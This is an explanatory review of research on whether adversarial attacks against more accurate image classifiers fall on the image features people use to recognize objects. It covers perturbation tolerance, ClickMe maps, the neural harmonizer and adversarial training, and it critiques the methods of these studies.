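# Adversarial alignment: do attacks on more accurate vision models target the features people use?

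## How attacks on image classifiers are measured against human vision

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) reported that as image classifiers have become more accurate, making them give a wrong answer has required larger changes to the image. They also reported that these changes fall less and less on the parts people use to recognize the object.

The classifiers are neural networks that take a photograph and return one of 1,000 category labels. The photographs and labels come from ImageNet, a public collection that has long been the standard test of object recognition. A model's ImageNet accuracy is the share of test photographs it labels correctly. An adversarial perturbation, or attack, is a small change to a photograph, computed to make a classifier mislabel it. It usually looks like faint noise. In one example from *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard,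 2015), such noise changes a network's label for a photograph from "whale" to "turtle", though a person would still call it a whale.

A model's resistance to attack is usually measured by the size of the smallest change that makes it fail, but this doesn't show where in the image the change falls. Linsley and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model tolerates very strong perturbations but still fails when the whole change is in one pixel at the edge of the picture, where nobody would look. They therefore measure location as well. They reason that if an attack has to distort a monkey's face, people will notice it more easily, and whatever makes the monkey hard for the model to recognize should make it hard for a person too, so the attacker gains little. The 2023 study did not test the prediction about human recognition by showing people attacked images.

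### Why attacks follow the gradient

A classifier computes a score for every category. Let f(x) be the score of the correct category for an image x, which is a long list of pixel values, and let d be a change to those values. The gradient ∇f(x) holds one slope per pixel: how fast the score rises as that pixel's value rises. For a small change,

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·d

where the dot product multiplies each pixel's change by its slope and adds up the results. The size of d is its l2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is also the straight-line distance between the original image and the changed one. Among all changes of a given size ε, the one that lowers the score most points exactly against the gradient, d = −ε∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖, and it lowers the score by ε‖∇f(x)‖. An attacker who wants the most effect for the least size puts large changes on pixels with steep slopes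 and hardly touches the rest.

For a linear classifier with two categories, where the label flips as f crosses zero, the approximation is exact. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that the smallest change that flips the label lies along the gradient and has length |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, which is the score's distance from zero divided by the overall steepness of the slopes. The location of the change depends only on the relative sizes of the slopes, so doubling every slope while keeping the score fixed would halve the size of the attack and leave it on the same pixels.

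A saliency map shows this same gradient, so a map of the attack should resemble it. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) had already compared saliency maps with human maps in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, a measure they call human feature alignment. The 2023 study compares the attack itself, instead of the saliency map, with the human maps.

The two are closely related but not identical. With 1,000 categories, the label changes when a rival category's score exceeds the correct one's, so the smallest change that switches the label depends on the difference between the two scores' gradients. In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) give a linear estimate of that change. For each rival, they divide the gap between the two scores by the length of the gradient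 difference, then take the lowest result. They found the estimate fairly realistic on ImageNet for versions of ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network.

Real networks are also nonlinear. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) explains that the smallest perturbation is perpendicular to the decision boundary, the surface where two categories tie. It therefore follows the gradient at the boundary, where the attack ends, and not necessarily the gradient at the original photograph. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observed this effect in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, using networks trained on small images of digits and objects. Larger perturbations matched the original image's gradient less closely, and some even pointed partly in the opposite direction. The match is therefore likely to be weakest in models that tolerate large perturbations, and a saliency map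 is a poor substitute for the attack in those models.

### Perturbation tolerance

Linsley and colleagues drew 1,000 photographs at random from ImageNet's validation set (images held back from training), one from each category. They needed an attack that was fast enough to run on hundreds of models, came close to the smallest possible change, and changed some pixels more than others. The last requirement ruled out the popular fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel up or down by the same amount in a single step, so the sizes of its changes can't be used to rank parts of the image for comparison with a human map.

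Linsley and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry and colleagues had proposed it as the strongest attack that uses only gradients, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. PGD limits the total change to an image to a length ε. At each step, it computes the gradient at the current image and uses it to change the image so that the correct answer becomes less likely. If the total change is then longer than ε, PGD shrinks it to that length. Linsley and colleagues ran three steps and kept pixel values within the range of ordinary images.

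The researchers used a binary search to find the smallest change, of size ε, with which PGD can fool the model. Suppose the search starts between 0 and 10. The program first attacks at size 5. If the model's prediction changes, the smallest size is at most 5, so the next trial is at 2.5. Otherwise, the next trial is at 7.5. Each trial halves the interval, and the search stops when the interval is narrower than a preset threshold. The program then records the l2 distance between the original photograph and the attacked one. *Perturbation tolerance* is the mean of that distance over the 1,000 photographs.

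The search finds the smallest perturbation size at which this attack succeeds. This is an upper estimate of the size needed to fool the model, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller perturbation. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks in *AttackBench* and found that only a few could fool the same models with smaller perturbations than the rest needed.

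An upper estimate can be too high by different factors for different models, which distorts comparisons between them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured two ImageNet networks, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, with their own method and with the fast gradient sign method. Their method found much smaller perturbations, and by its measurements CaffeNet was the more robust network (0.0027 against 0.0019, as a fraction of the image's own l2 norm). By the fast gradient sign method, GoogLeNet was more robust, at 0.047 against 0.035. Part of that gap comes from how they set the fast gradient sign method, with one step size large enough to fool the network on 90% of images. Even so, a weak attack can evidently reverse a ranking, which matters for the 2023 claim because that claim is about rankings.

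Three steps of PGD are better than one, but still few. Linsley and colleagues compared three-step PGD with the Carlini-Wagner attack, a much slower method that searches directly for the nearest image that fools the model, on 100 models and 100 photographs. Across models, the rank correlation between the two attacks was 0.71 for tolerance and 0.87 for alignment. The choice of method therefore seems to affect where in the image an attack falls less than how large the attack has to be. With a correlation of 0.71, many pairs of models could still rank in the opposite order on tolerance under the other attack.

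An l2 distance adds up over pixels, so the same average change per pixel gives a figure 1.5 times as large on a 336 by 336 pixel image as on a 224 by 224 one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues remove this effect by dividing by the norm of the image. Linsley and colleagues report the plain distance, even though they prepared each photograph to suit the model under attack. They also give the search range as 0.001 to 10 but report average tolerances of 14.69 and 23.95 for two models, so the range and the results can hardly be on the same scale. The figures are safer for comparing models with the same input size than for measuring absolute amounts of visible change.

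### ClickMe maps

The human data for the comparison come from ClickMe, an online game that Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues describe in *Learning what and where to attend* (2018). Players saw an ImageNet photograph labeled with its category and used the mouse to paint over the parts most informative for recognizing the object. A neural network then classified the object from the painted parts alone. The sooner the correct category appeared among the network's top five predictions, the more points the player earned. If it did not appear within seven seconds, the round ended without points, which happened about half the time.

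Over eight months in 2017, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs, or about 2.4 per photograph. A location's importance is the share of players who painted it. Maps of animals center on the face, even for snakes, and maps of vehicles highlight wheels, engines and cockpits. These are the *diagnostic features* of the 2023 claim.

Linsley and colleagues argue in the 2018 paper that players did not learn to paint what helps networks instead of what helps people, even though their partner was a network. Players could not see what the network received, and the 200 most active players got a correct answer from it equally often in the first and second halves of their rounds (53.6%).

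Because painted maps record what people believe they use, the same team also tested behavior. They flashed photographs for 400 milliseconds to 120 online participants, who quickly decided whether each showed an animal. Noise hid all but a chosen part of each picture. When ClickMe maps determined the visible part, accuracy reached its ceiling with only 6% of the pixels visible. For participants whose visible part came from maps of what draws attention when people view images without a task, accuracy did not reach its ceiling until the whole image was visible. The regions that ClickMe marks are therefore enough for fast recognition, at least for animals. The experiment hid parts of the pictures rather than altering them, so it does not show whether faint noise on those regions would disturb a viewer.

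When two random players painted the same photograph, the average rank correlation between their maps was 0.58, compared with 0.18 when they painted different photographs. The correlation across different photographs is probably above zero because selections cluster near the middle of the frame, a center bias that Fel and colleagues also note. They split the players into random halves 1,000 times and found an average correlation of 0.66 between the halves' maps. They divide their own scores by this figure, so that 100% means agreement as good as that among people. The 2023 study does not correct its adversarial alignment scores in this way. A raw score of 0.33 there would be half the human level, and an attack that favored the middle of every photograph could score above zero without following any feature of the object.

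The three papers conflict on whether ClickMe includes photographs from ImageNet's validation set. The 2018 paper says it does not, while Fel and colleagues describe the same 196,499 photographs as a mix from the training and validation sets. The 2023 procedure requires validation photographs with ClickMe maps. If the 2018 description is right, the test images may have come from the training set, in which case the models would already have been trained on them.

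### Adversarial alignment, with a worked example

Linsley and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation to compare an attack with a ClickMe map. It replaces the values in each map with their ranks and measures how well the two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. With n locations and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σr²/(n(n² − 1)), where r is the difference between a location's two ranks. *Adversarial alignment* is the mean of this correlation over the 1,000 photographs.

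The table uses a hypothetical photograph of a monkey with five regions instead of many thousands of pixels. It lists how important each region is to people and how much each of two attacks changes it, with ranks in parentheses.

| Region | Human importance | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.9 (1) | 0.5 (1) | 0.4 (4) |
| Body | 0.6 (2) | 0.3 (3) | 0.2 (5) |
| Paw | 0.4 (3) | 0.4 (2) | 0.6 (3) |
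| Grass | 0.2 (4) | 0.1 (5) | 1.0 (1) |
| Sky | 0.1 (5) | 0.2 (4) | 0.8 (2) |

The squared changes in attack A add up to 0.55, so its l2 size is √0.55, or 0.74. Its ranks differ from the human ranks by one place in four regions, so Σr² = 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The squared changes in attack B add up to 2.2, so its l2 size is 1.48. Its ranks differ from the human ranks by three places in four regions, so Σr² = 36 and the correlation is 1 − 216/120 = −0.8.

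Suppose the smallest attack that fools one model on a photograph is twice as large as the smallest that fools another, but falls mostly on grass and sky instead of the features people use to recognize the object. The first model is more robust when measured by the size of the attack, but worse when measured by its location. Linsley and colleagues report this pattern for the most accurate classifiers.

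A model need not trade tolerance for alignment under these measures. Doubling every change in attack A raises its size to 1.48, the same as B's, but leaves the ranks and the correlation of 0.8 unchanged. A model that only this doubled attack could fool would have both high tolerance and high alignment. Linsley and colleagues hoped to get this combination from the neural harmonizer, which trains networks on human importance maps.

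## The survey of existing models: larger perturbations, lower alignment

For their 2023 survey, Linsley and colleagues measured perturbation tolerance and adversarial alignment in 283 models, chosen to represent about a decade of image classifiers. The models include 127 convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which compare learned patterns with the image at every position. Another 123 are vision transformers (ViTs), which divide the image into patches and relate each patch to the others. Fifteen models combine the two designs. The remaining 18 appear to be 14 models trained with the neural harmonizer and 4 adversarially trained ones.

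In the notes published with their code, Linsley and colleagues count 125 CNNs and 121 ViTs and list four "baseline" models separately. These are probably the two CNNs and two ViTs the researchers trained without the harmonizer for comparison, which would account for the difference. Most of the other models came already trained from TIMM, a public library. The researchers took the accuracy figures from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models.

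### Two opposite trends

Attacks on more accurate models tended to need larger perturbations, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between ImageNet accuracy and perturbation tolerance. They also tended to fall less on the features that people consider important, with a rank correlation of −0.53 between accuracy and adversarial alignment. By the squared correlations, a model's accuracy rank accounts for 49% of the variance in tolerance rank but only 28% of the variance in alignment rank. The alignment trend is therefore weaker, and many models depart from it.

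The most accurate model in the survey, a very large ViT called EVA-giant, labeled 89.57% of the ImageNet test photographs correctly. Its adversarial alignment was −0.15, meaning attacks fell slightly more on the parts people consider unimportant, mainly the background. MixNet-L, a small CNN with an accuracy of 78.98%, scored 0.38. Linsley and colleagues also looked at attacked photographs for six large ViTs with accuracies above 86% and found that the noise was often visible but rarely fell on the features people use.

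ViTs were more tolerant than CNNs on average but less well aligned. When the researchers plotted tolerance against alignment, they found some models with high tolerance and poorly aligned attacks, and others with low tolerance and moderately aligned attacks. Hardly any ordinary model scored well on both. The plot adds evidence of a trade-off beyond the correlations of accuracy with tolerance (0.70) and alignment (−0.53), because those two figures would allow a correlation between tolerance and alignment anywhere from −0.98 to 0.23.

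*Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 workshop paper by Feng, Linsley and colleagues, reported the same two trends. Mostly the same researchers wrote both papers, so the later one is an update and not an independent replication.

### The same drift in saliency maps

Fel and colleagues had already found models drifting away from human maps in 2022, when they compared the saliency maps of 84 models with ClickMe maps. The closest match was DenseNet121, a CNN whose human feature alignment was 38% of the agreement among people. ConvNeXt, the most accurate model they tested at 85.8%, and BagNet33, with an accuracy of 63%, both reached 22%. Alignment therefore fell among models more accurate than DenseNet121, but not steadily across the whole range of accuracy.

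Only 42 of the 84 models scored higher than a simple control, a single map made by averaging the ClickMe maps. The researchers compared this average map, which mostly marks the middle of the frame, with the ClickMe map for each photograph. The 2023 paper reports no such control for attacks, so it is hard to tell how much of MixNet-L's 0.38 comes from a shared preference for the center.

The two surveys are also only partly independent evidence. Small attacks and saliency maps both reflect the model's gradient, so if a model's saliency maps shift toward the background, its attacks usually will too. Both surveys use the ClickMe maps, and several researchers worked on both.

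In one of two other tests of the drift, Fel and colleagues repeated the comparison with maps of 200 photographs from Clicktionary, an earlier game in which a second person, instead of a network, had to recognize the object. The trend was similar.

They also ran an experiment that needs no gradients. They showed 199 online participants photographs in which noise hid everything except a chosen share of the most important pixels, from 1% to 100%. Participants had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each picture contained an animal. The researchers gave the models the same pictures and compared how quickly accuracy rose as more pixels became visible. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to resemble people less, and the closest match was again a weak classifier, BagNet33. This evidence for the drift is more independent than the saliency maps, but it concerns the use of visible features,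 not the effect of attacks.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found a similar rise and fall in how well models predict the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a brain area important for recognizing objects. Up to about 70% ImageNet accuracy, more accurate models gave better predictions, and the best explained roughly half of the variance in the neurons' responses. Beyond that point, the best predictions worsened as accuracy rose.

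The researchers found a similar reversal when they compared hundreds of TIMM models with a second set of recordings, which map how neurons respond to different parts of the same picture. EVA-02, a model from 2023 that outperformed people on a corrected version of ImageNet, matched the neurons no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019. When they compared saliency maps with ClickMe maps, alignment was highest for an adversarially trained network and dropped sharply among more accurate models.

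The neuron recordings make it less likely that the drift is peculiar to ClickMe, because they don't rely on painted maps. But they don't involve attacks either, so they can't show which parts of an image an attack on a given model will target.

### Shortcuts in ImageNet

Fel and colleagues suggest that the more accurate models partly exploit shortcuts, which are features that tend to appear with a label in the dataset but aren't part of the object. A model might learn that a certain background or watermark usually accompanies a category, which raises test accuracy as long as the test photographs contain it too. The researchers consider it equally likely that recent models have become better than people at ImageNet, and that their strategies could differ for that reason. They add that errors in ImageNet's labels make such superiority hard to interpret.

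In the 2025 article, Linsley and colleagues lean toward the explanation that models use different features from people, such as background textures and overall image statistics. They show saliency maps in which an ordinary ViT relies on watermarks and backgrounds, whereas people marked the object.

The location of an attack is weaker evidence for shortcuts than it may appear, because it depends on how steep the model's gradient is in one part of the image relative to the others. If training made a model less sensitive to noise on a monkey's face, the attack would move toward the grass even if the model relied on the grass no more than before. This is an inference from the gradient derivation, and the surveys do not rule it out.

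A more direct test would be to replace the background or remove the watermark and check whether the label changes. Fel and colleagues come closest to this in their animal experiment, where an ordinary ViT used the important pixels less efficiently than people did to reach correct decisions. This result is consistent with reliance on context, but the surrounding noise, which was absent from the ViT's training data, could also have disrupted its performance.

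### Accuracy, scale and design

Linsley and colleagues describe their results as effects of scale, meaning the number of parameters and the amount of training data, but their plots show accuracy on the horizontal axis. Accuracy also depends on network design, training method and input image size, so a trend with accuracy doesn't show that adding parameters or data moves attacks off the object.

The 2025 article examines this more closely for similarity to neurons. It splits the models at the point where the trend turned and tests which properties account for differences in neural alignment. Among the less accurate models, ImageNet accuracy and training dataset size accounted for differences. Among the more accurate ones, no design choice did, including the number of parameters or layers, the variety of training data and whether the model was a ViT. For saliency maps, the links with training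 data and method also disappeared in the more accurate group. These analyses do not cover attacks, but they do not support the idea that size itself drives the decline.

Pooling CNNs and ViTs could also create a negative correlation between accuracy and alignment that doesn't exist within either group. This would happen if ViTs were more accurate than CNNs and their design, rather than their accuracy, made their attacks less aligned.

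The paper's test statistics, 9.12 for tolerance and 18.73 for alignment, allow a rough estimate of how much a model's design matters. This estimate is an inference, not a result of the study, and it assumes an ordinary comparison of two group means. For 250 models, the share of variance associated with the group is then t²/(t² + 248), or about 25% for tolerance and 59% for alignment. The corresponding shares for accuracy are 49% and 28%, so design appears to matter less than accuracy for tolerance, but more for alignment.

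If design were the only link between accuracy and tolerance, their correlation would be the product of two others: accuracy with design, and design with tolerance. The correlation between design and tolerance is about √0.25, or 0.50, so the product could be at most 0.50. The observed correlation is 0.70, so design alone can't explain the tolerance trend. Design's correlation with alignment is higher, about √0.59, or 0.77. A correlation of 0.69 between accuracy and design would then be enough to produce the −0.53 correlation between accuracy and alignment, without any effect of accuracy within either group. These numbers are only approximate because they mix ordinary and rank correlations. Separate correlations for CNNs and ViTs would give a much better answer, but the paper does not report them.

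Other evidence suggests that the alignment trend is not just a difference between CNNs and ViTs. DenseNet121 and ConvNeXt are both CNNs, and only 10 of the 84 models in the 2022 survey were ViTs. The 2023 paper describes a steep rise in tolerance among the ViTs alone.

Many of the 283 models are also closely related, including 22 from the RegNet family and 28 from the XCiT family. Models in the same family often share a design and training method, so they are not independent observations. The paper's p-values, all below 0.001, therefore probably overstate the strength of the evidence, though a correlation of 0.70 is too large to dismiss for this reason.

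### Problems in measuring tolerance

Input size is one of three features of the procedure that may have raised the tolerance scores of accurate models. EVA-giant takes 336-pixel images, which alone makes its l2 figures 1.5 times those of a 224-pixel model. If accurate models in the survey generally take larger images, part of the correlation between accuracy and tolerance comes from measuring tolerance in l2 distance.

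Neither the paper nor the notes published with the code mention leaving out photographs that a model mislabels before any attack. The printed algorithm compares the model's answer on the attacked photograph with the correct label, so nearly every trial on such a photograph would count as a success. The binary search would then move down to its lower limit, and the program would record a tolerance close to zero.

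If the researchers kept photographs that a model mislabels, its tolerance would be roughly its average on photographs it labels correctly, multiplied by its accuracy. EVA-giant would then score 13% higher than MixNet-L (0.8957/0.7898 = 1.13) even if both were equally hard to fool on photographs they label correctly. Together with the larger input, this could put EVA-giant 70% above a 224-pixel model with MixNet-L's accuracy (1.5 × 1.13 = 1.70), which is similar to the gap between the only two average tolerances reported in the paper, 14.69 and 23.95. These possible biases are inferred, and only a new analysis of the data could show how much of the 0.70 they explain.

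The attack used only three steps of PGD, so it may also have been too weak. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, a workshop paper from October 2025, Hoak, Li and McDaniel point to gradient masking, where a network's gradient does not lead an attack toward nearby images that would fool the model, so PGD fails even though the model is vulnerable. They had to drop seven models with a simulated early visual cortex from their own survey because of this problem, and they suspect that earlier work overestimated the robustness of such models. Weak attacks would bias the 2023 survey's trend only if they failed more often on accurate models, which that survey did not test.

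The Carlini-Wagner check by Linsley and colleagues, on 50 CNNs and 50 ViTs, does not settle this, because the two attacks agreed less on tolerance (0.71) than on alignment (0.87). The paper does not give the correlations with accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack, but the other figures limit their possible values. If all the figures held for the same models, accuracy's correlation with tolerance could be anywhere from about 0 to 1, and its correlation with alignment anywhere from −0.88 to −0.04. A better attack could in principle erase the tolerance trend, but the alignment trend would remain negative. If the disagreements between the attacks are unrelated to accuracy, the likely correlations are near 0.50 for tolerance and −0.46 for alignment.

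A further check measured only tolerance, using PGD with an l-infinity limit, which caps the change to each pixel instead of the total change. The main text gives a correlation of 0.72 as evidence that the trend with accuracy also holds for this attack, but the appendix describes the same 0.72 as the correlation between l2 and l-infinity tolerance. If the appendix is correct, the figure shows only that the two versions of PGD rank models similarly.

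Even an accurate l2 size gives limited information about what a viewer would see. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows two altered versions of an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. In one, a pineapple has replaced the bird, and in the other, random noise covers the picture. Both changes have an l2 size of 19. Changes of equal size can therefore look very different, which weakens the 2023 paper's suggestion that scale may be enough to make attacks detectable.

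### Human-likeness and robustness under stronger attacks

Hoak and colleagues used a stronger attack to test whether models that resemble human or primate vision are harder to fool. They collected 144 models and their scores on 105 tests from Brain-Score, a public project that compares networks with biological vision. The neural tests compare a model's internal activity with brain recordings, and the behavioral tests compare its answers and errors with those of people. The engineering tests measure performance on tasks such as ImageNet and the recognition of distorted pictures.

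The researchers attacked each model with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes one that doesn't use gradients. They allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.25, 0.5 or 1 step on a scale of 255 steps from black to white. They recorded robust accuracy, the share of photographs that a model still labels correctly under attack.

Average scores predicted little of the variance in robust accuracy. At the smallest perturbation size, neural scores explained 9% of it, behavioral scores 6% and engineering scores 19%. At the largest size, none of the three relationships was statistically significant. Hoak and colleagues' February 2025 preprint had reported higher figures of up to 13%, 7.1% and 27% for 118 models, so the relationships weakened when they enlarged the sample.

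These results bear on the 2023 tolerance trend because the engineering tests include ImageNet accuracy. For a vanishingly small perturbation, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy, so some correlation at the smallest size is almost unavoidable. This built-in correlation weakens as the perturbations grow, and engineering scores explained only 2% of the variance at the largest size. The comparison is indirect, since Hoak and colleagues averaged many tests and used l-infinity limits. Still, the results give reason to doubt that accuracy and robustness are as closely related under strong attacks as the 0.70 suggests.

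Their survey does not measure where attacks fall, so it can't confirm or contradict the decline in adversarial alignment. But it shows that the trade-off in the 2023 survey doesn't necessarily apply to other kinds of similarity to human vision. Some individual tests predicted robustness much better than the averages did. At the largest perturbation size, the most robust models tended to classify objects by shape instead of texture, as people do, and to respond to natural textures more like neurons in the second visual area of the brain.

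## Training experiments: human importance maps and adversarial training

The surveyed models differ in design, size, data and training at once. A training experiment can hold most of these fixed and change only what the network learns to do, so it gives better evidence about what moves an attack onto or off the object. Linsley and colleagues tried both the neural harmonizer and adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set.

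### The neural harmonizer's loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Fel and colleagues introduced the harmonizer in 2022 with a loss in three parts:

loss = λ₁ × map penalty + classification loss + λ₂ × sum of squared weights

The classification loss, standard for image classifiers, is low when the model gives the correct category a high probability. The last term, also common, keeps the weights small. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the map penalty and the weight term.

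To calculate the map penalty, the program first computes the model's saliency map for a photograph. It then makes progressively smaller copies of this map and the ClickMe map, blurring each copy before shrinking it to make the next. At every scale, it standardizes each map by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then sets negative values to zero. The penalty is the l2 distance between the two maps, summed over the scales.

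Fel and colleagues say they blur the maps and remove negative values because the human maps are imprecise. Players did not mark exact pixels, so the coarse copies let a model learn the right region without matching its outline. Keeping only the positive values limits the comparison to the areas that matter most. Standardizing keeps the size of the values in either map from affecting the comparison, which avoids problems in training.

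The monkey photograph from the earlier example shows the penalty's effect at a single scale. Standardizing the human importance values and dropping the negative ones leaves 1.60 for the face, 0.56 for the body and zero elsewhere. The same steps turn a saliency map with attack A's values into 1.41 for the face and 0.71 for the paw, a distance of 0.92 from the human map. A map with attack B's values becomes 1.41 for the grass and 0.71 for the sky, a distance of 2.32. The penalty therefore pushes a model from B toward A. Doubling every slope would change neither distance, so the penalty does not directly control how steep the gradient is.

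The researchers trained on the whole ImageNet training set, but ClickMe covers only part of it. For photographs without a human map, they left out the map penalty and kept the classification loss.

### Accuracy, alignment and tolerance after harmonizing

Fel and colleagues harmonized four networks. A ViT's human feature alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the agreement among people (from about 0.19 to 0.48 as a plain correlation), and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4%. ResNet50 and VGG16, an older CNN, also improved on both measures. EfficientNetB0 became much better aligned but hardly more accurate.

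The researchers checked that ResNet50 and VGG16 matched published performance when trained with the same recipe but without the harmonizer. They report no such check for the ViT, so the recipe may account for part of its 4%.

Linsley and colleagues extended the set to 14 networks in 2023, including several versions of two newer designs trained with different loss settings. The alignment figures in the table are for saliency maps, not attacks.

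| Harmonized network | Versions | ImageNet accuracy | Human feature alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 1 | 69.3% | 61.5% |
| ResNet50 | 1 | 77.2% | 45.0% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 1 | 77.5% | 52.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1 | 75.7% | 72.6% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 6 | 75.4–75.9% | 71.1–74.5% |
| MaxViT Tiny | 4 | 78.1–78.6% | 45.3–59.0% |

The researchers also trained four of these designs without the map penalty as controls, but the controls' accuracies are not in the text or tables. Comparing versions of MaxViT Tiny trained with different values of the setting λ is a partial substitute. As λ rose from 1 to 10, alignment increased from 45.3% to 59.0% and accuracy fell from 78.6% to 78.1%. With the same increase in λ, ConvNeXt Tiny's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 75.4%, while its alignment stayed at 73.2%. Training more strongly for human-like maps may therefore reduce accuracy slightly, although single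 training runs could differ by half a point by chance.

Attacks on the harmonized models matched the ClickMe maps better than attacks on any other model in the study. The statistical test (t = 15.63) compares the harmonized models' average with the best-aligned ordinary model across the 1,000 photographs. The test shows that the difference is consistent across photographs, but it doesn't measure how much the difference would vary if the researchers retrained the networks. In the paper's examples, an attack on a harmonized model distorts a monkey's face and leaves the rest of the picture alone.

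Tolerance also rose. The harmonized ResNet50 reached 14.69, about 61% of the 23.95 for an adversarially trained ResNet50, and was 14% more accurate. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was therefore about 63% if the 14% means percentage points, or 68% if it means a relative difference. If the averages counted photographs that a model mislabels before any attack as near-zero values, they would understate the less accurate network's tolerance by more. Dividing each tolerance by accuracy to correct for this would leave the harmonized network with about half the tolerance of the adversarially trained one.

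All 14 harmonized networks are less accurate than MixNet-L and more than ten points less accurate than EVA-giant. The researchers harmonized only models trained on ImageNet alone, because ClickMe has no maps for other datasets. They suspect that the method would also work on larger models, given more human maps or computer-estimated ones. Their experiments show that training can raise alignment in fairly small networks, but the decline in alignment that prompted the work is worst in large ones.

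### The circularity objection

An attack roughly follows the model's gradient, and the harmonizer trains that gradient to match ClickMe maps. This training should therefore improve a score that compares attacks with ClickMe maps, almost by construction. If this objection holds, the 2023 result shows that the training worked but gives little independent evidence that the model recognizes objects as people do.

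The 2018 paper indicates that ClickMe has no photographs from ImageNet's validation set. If so, the harmonizer may have trained on the same maps later used to score it, an advantage no other model had. If the test photographs did come from the validation set, as a defender could reply, the models could not have memorized the maps, but the harmonizer would still have been trained and tested on the same kind of map.

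The rise in tolerance is harder to dismiss as circular, because the size of an attack depends on the steepness of the gradient, which the map penalty does not measure. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) provides independent support for a link between robustness and gradients that look meaningful to people. Classifiers trained directly to have such gradients became considerably harder to fool on several datasets and model designs, and the better the gradients matched, the more robust the classifiers were.

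Gradient masking, which Hoak and colleagues encountered in their survey, could also explain the rise. The harmonizer changes the gradient that PGD follows. If this made the gradient less useful for finding adversarial perturbations, PGD would need a larger perturbation even though the model was no harder to fool. Linsley and colleagues do not report a gradient-free attack on the harmonized models, or say whether their small Carlini-Wagner check included any of them.

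In the 2022 experiments, harmonized networks also had better-aligned saliency maps on Clicktionary, whose photographs do not overlap with ClickMe's. This makes it unlikely that the networks learned only quirks of ClickMe, but Fel and colleagues did not test attacks on Clicktionary.

The animal experiment is the better reply because it needs no gradients. The harmonized ViT's accuracy rose with the number of visible pixels much as people's did, although no term in its loss rewarded this. Among ordinary models, the correlation between alignment with ClickMe and similarity to people in this task was only 0.51, so a better map does not guarantee more human-like decisions.

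Fel and colleagues also traced how the same ViT's layers pass information between image patches, which gives a second kind of importance map. Puzzlingly, harmonizing hardly changed how well this map matched ClickMe (0.38 with harmonizing, 0.393 without). They conclude that the harmonizer changes how the ViT turns visual information into a decision, not where it attends. The result could also mean that training mostly reshaped the gradient, but then the improvement in the animal experiment would be hard to explain.

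### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, the older remedy, attacks the training images at each step and adjusts the network so that it still gives the right label. This trains the network only for stability and uses no human data.

Adversarial training can nevertheless make gradients look more human. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reported that the gradients of adversarially trained networks line up with features that people can see, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same in networks made robust by randomized smoothing, a different defense that averages a classifier's answers over noisy copies of an image.

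Linsley and colleagues trained four ResNets on adversarial attacks, using a different l-infinity limit for each network. They describe these networks as a partial exception to the trade-off, with high tolerance and moderate alignment but low accuracy. In their examples, attacks on these networks still changed the surroundings at least as much as the object. Feng and colleagues report more favorable results for adversarial training in a 2025 workshop paper. They found that adversarial training and harmonizing both significantly increase tolerance and alignment, but that only harmonized models keep their ImageNet accuracy.

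Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training often made networks more sensitive to changes in background. They compared 20 adversarially trained ResNets with ordinary ones on pictures whose backgrounds other researchers had replaced. They measured how much accuracy fell when the new background came from a random category instead of the object's own. Nine of the ten networks trained on l2 attacks lost more accuracy than ordinary networks did, as did five of the ten trained on l-infinity attacks. One ResNet50 trained on strong l2 attacks lost 18.9% of its accuracy, against 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart.

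Their explanation starts from a linear model that predicts a number from weighted features. An attack of size ε can shift the prediction by at most ε times a norm of the weights. This norm is the l2 norm for l2 attacks and the sum of the weights' absolute values for l-infinity attacks.

Suppose a background feature always has the same value as an object feature. A model can put a weight of 1 on the object, or 0.5 on each, and make identical predictions. An l2 attack of size ε can shift the output by up to ε in the first case but only 0.71ε in the second, so training on such attacks favors using the background too. An l-infinity attack can shift the output by up to ε in both cases, because it can change every feature by up to ε at once. Under this attack, the model gains from using the background only if the background feature varies more strongly than the object feature. If the background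 values were three times as large, the model could make the same predictions with a weight of one third on the background alone, and the largest shift would fall to ε/3.

This matches the stronger effect for l2 training. The 2023 study tested only networks trained on l-infinity attacks, and networks trained on l2 attacks might have scored worse on alignment. But greater use of backgrounds does not strictly contradict moderate adversarial alignment, because a network can be insensitive to faint noise on a grass background and still change its answer when someone replaces all the grass with water.

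### How many images a robust network accepts

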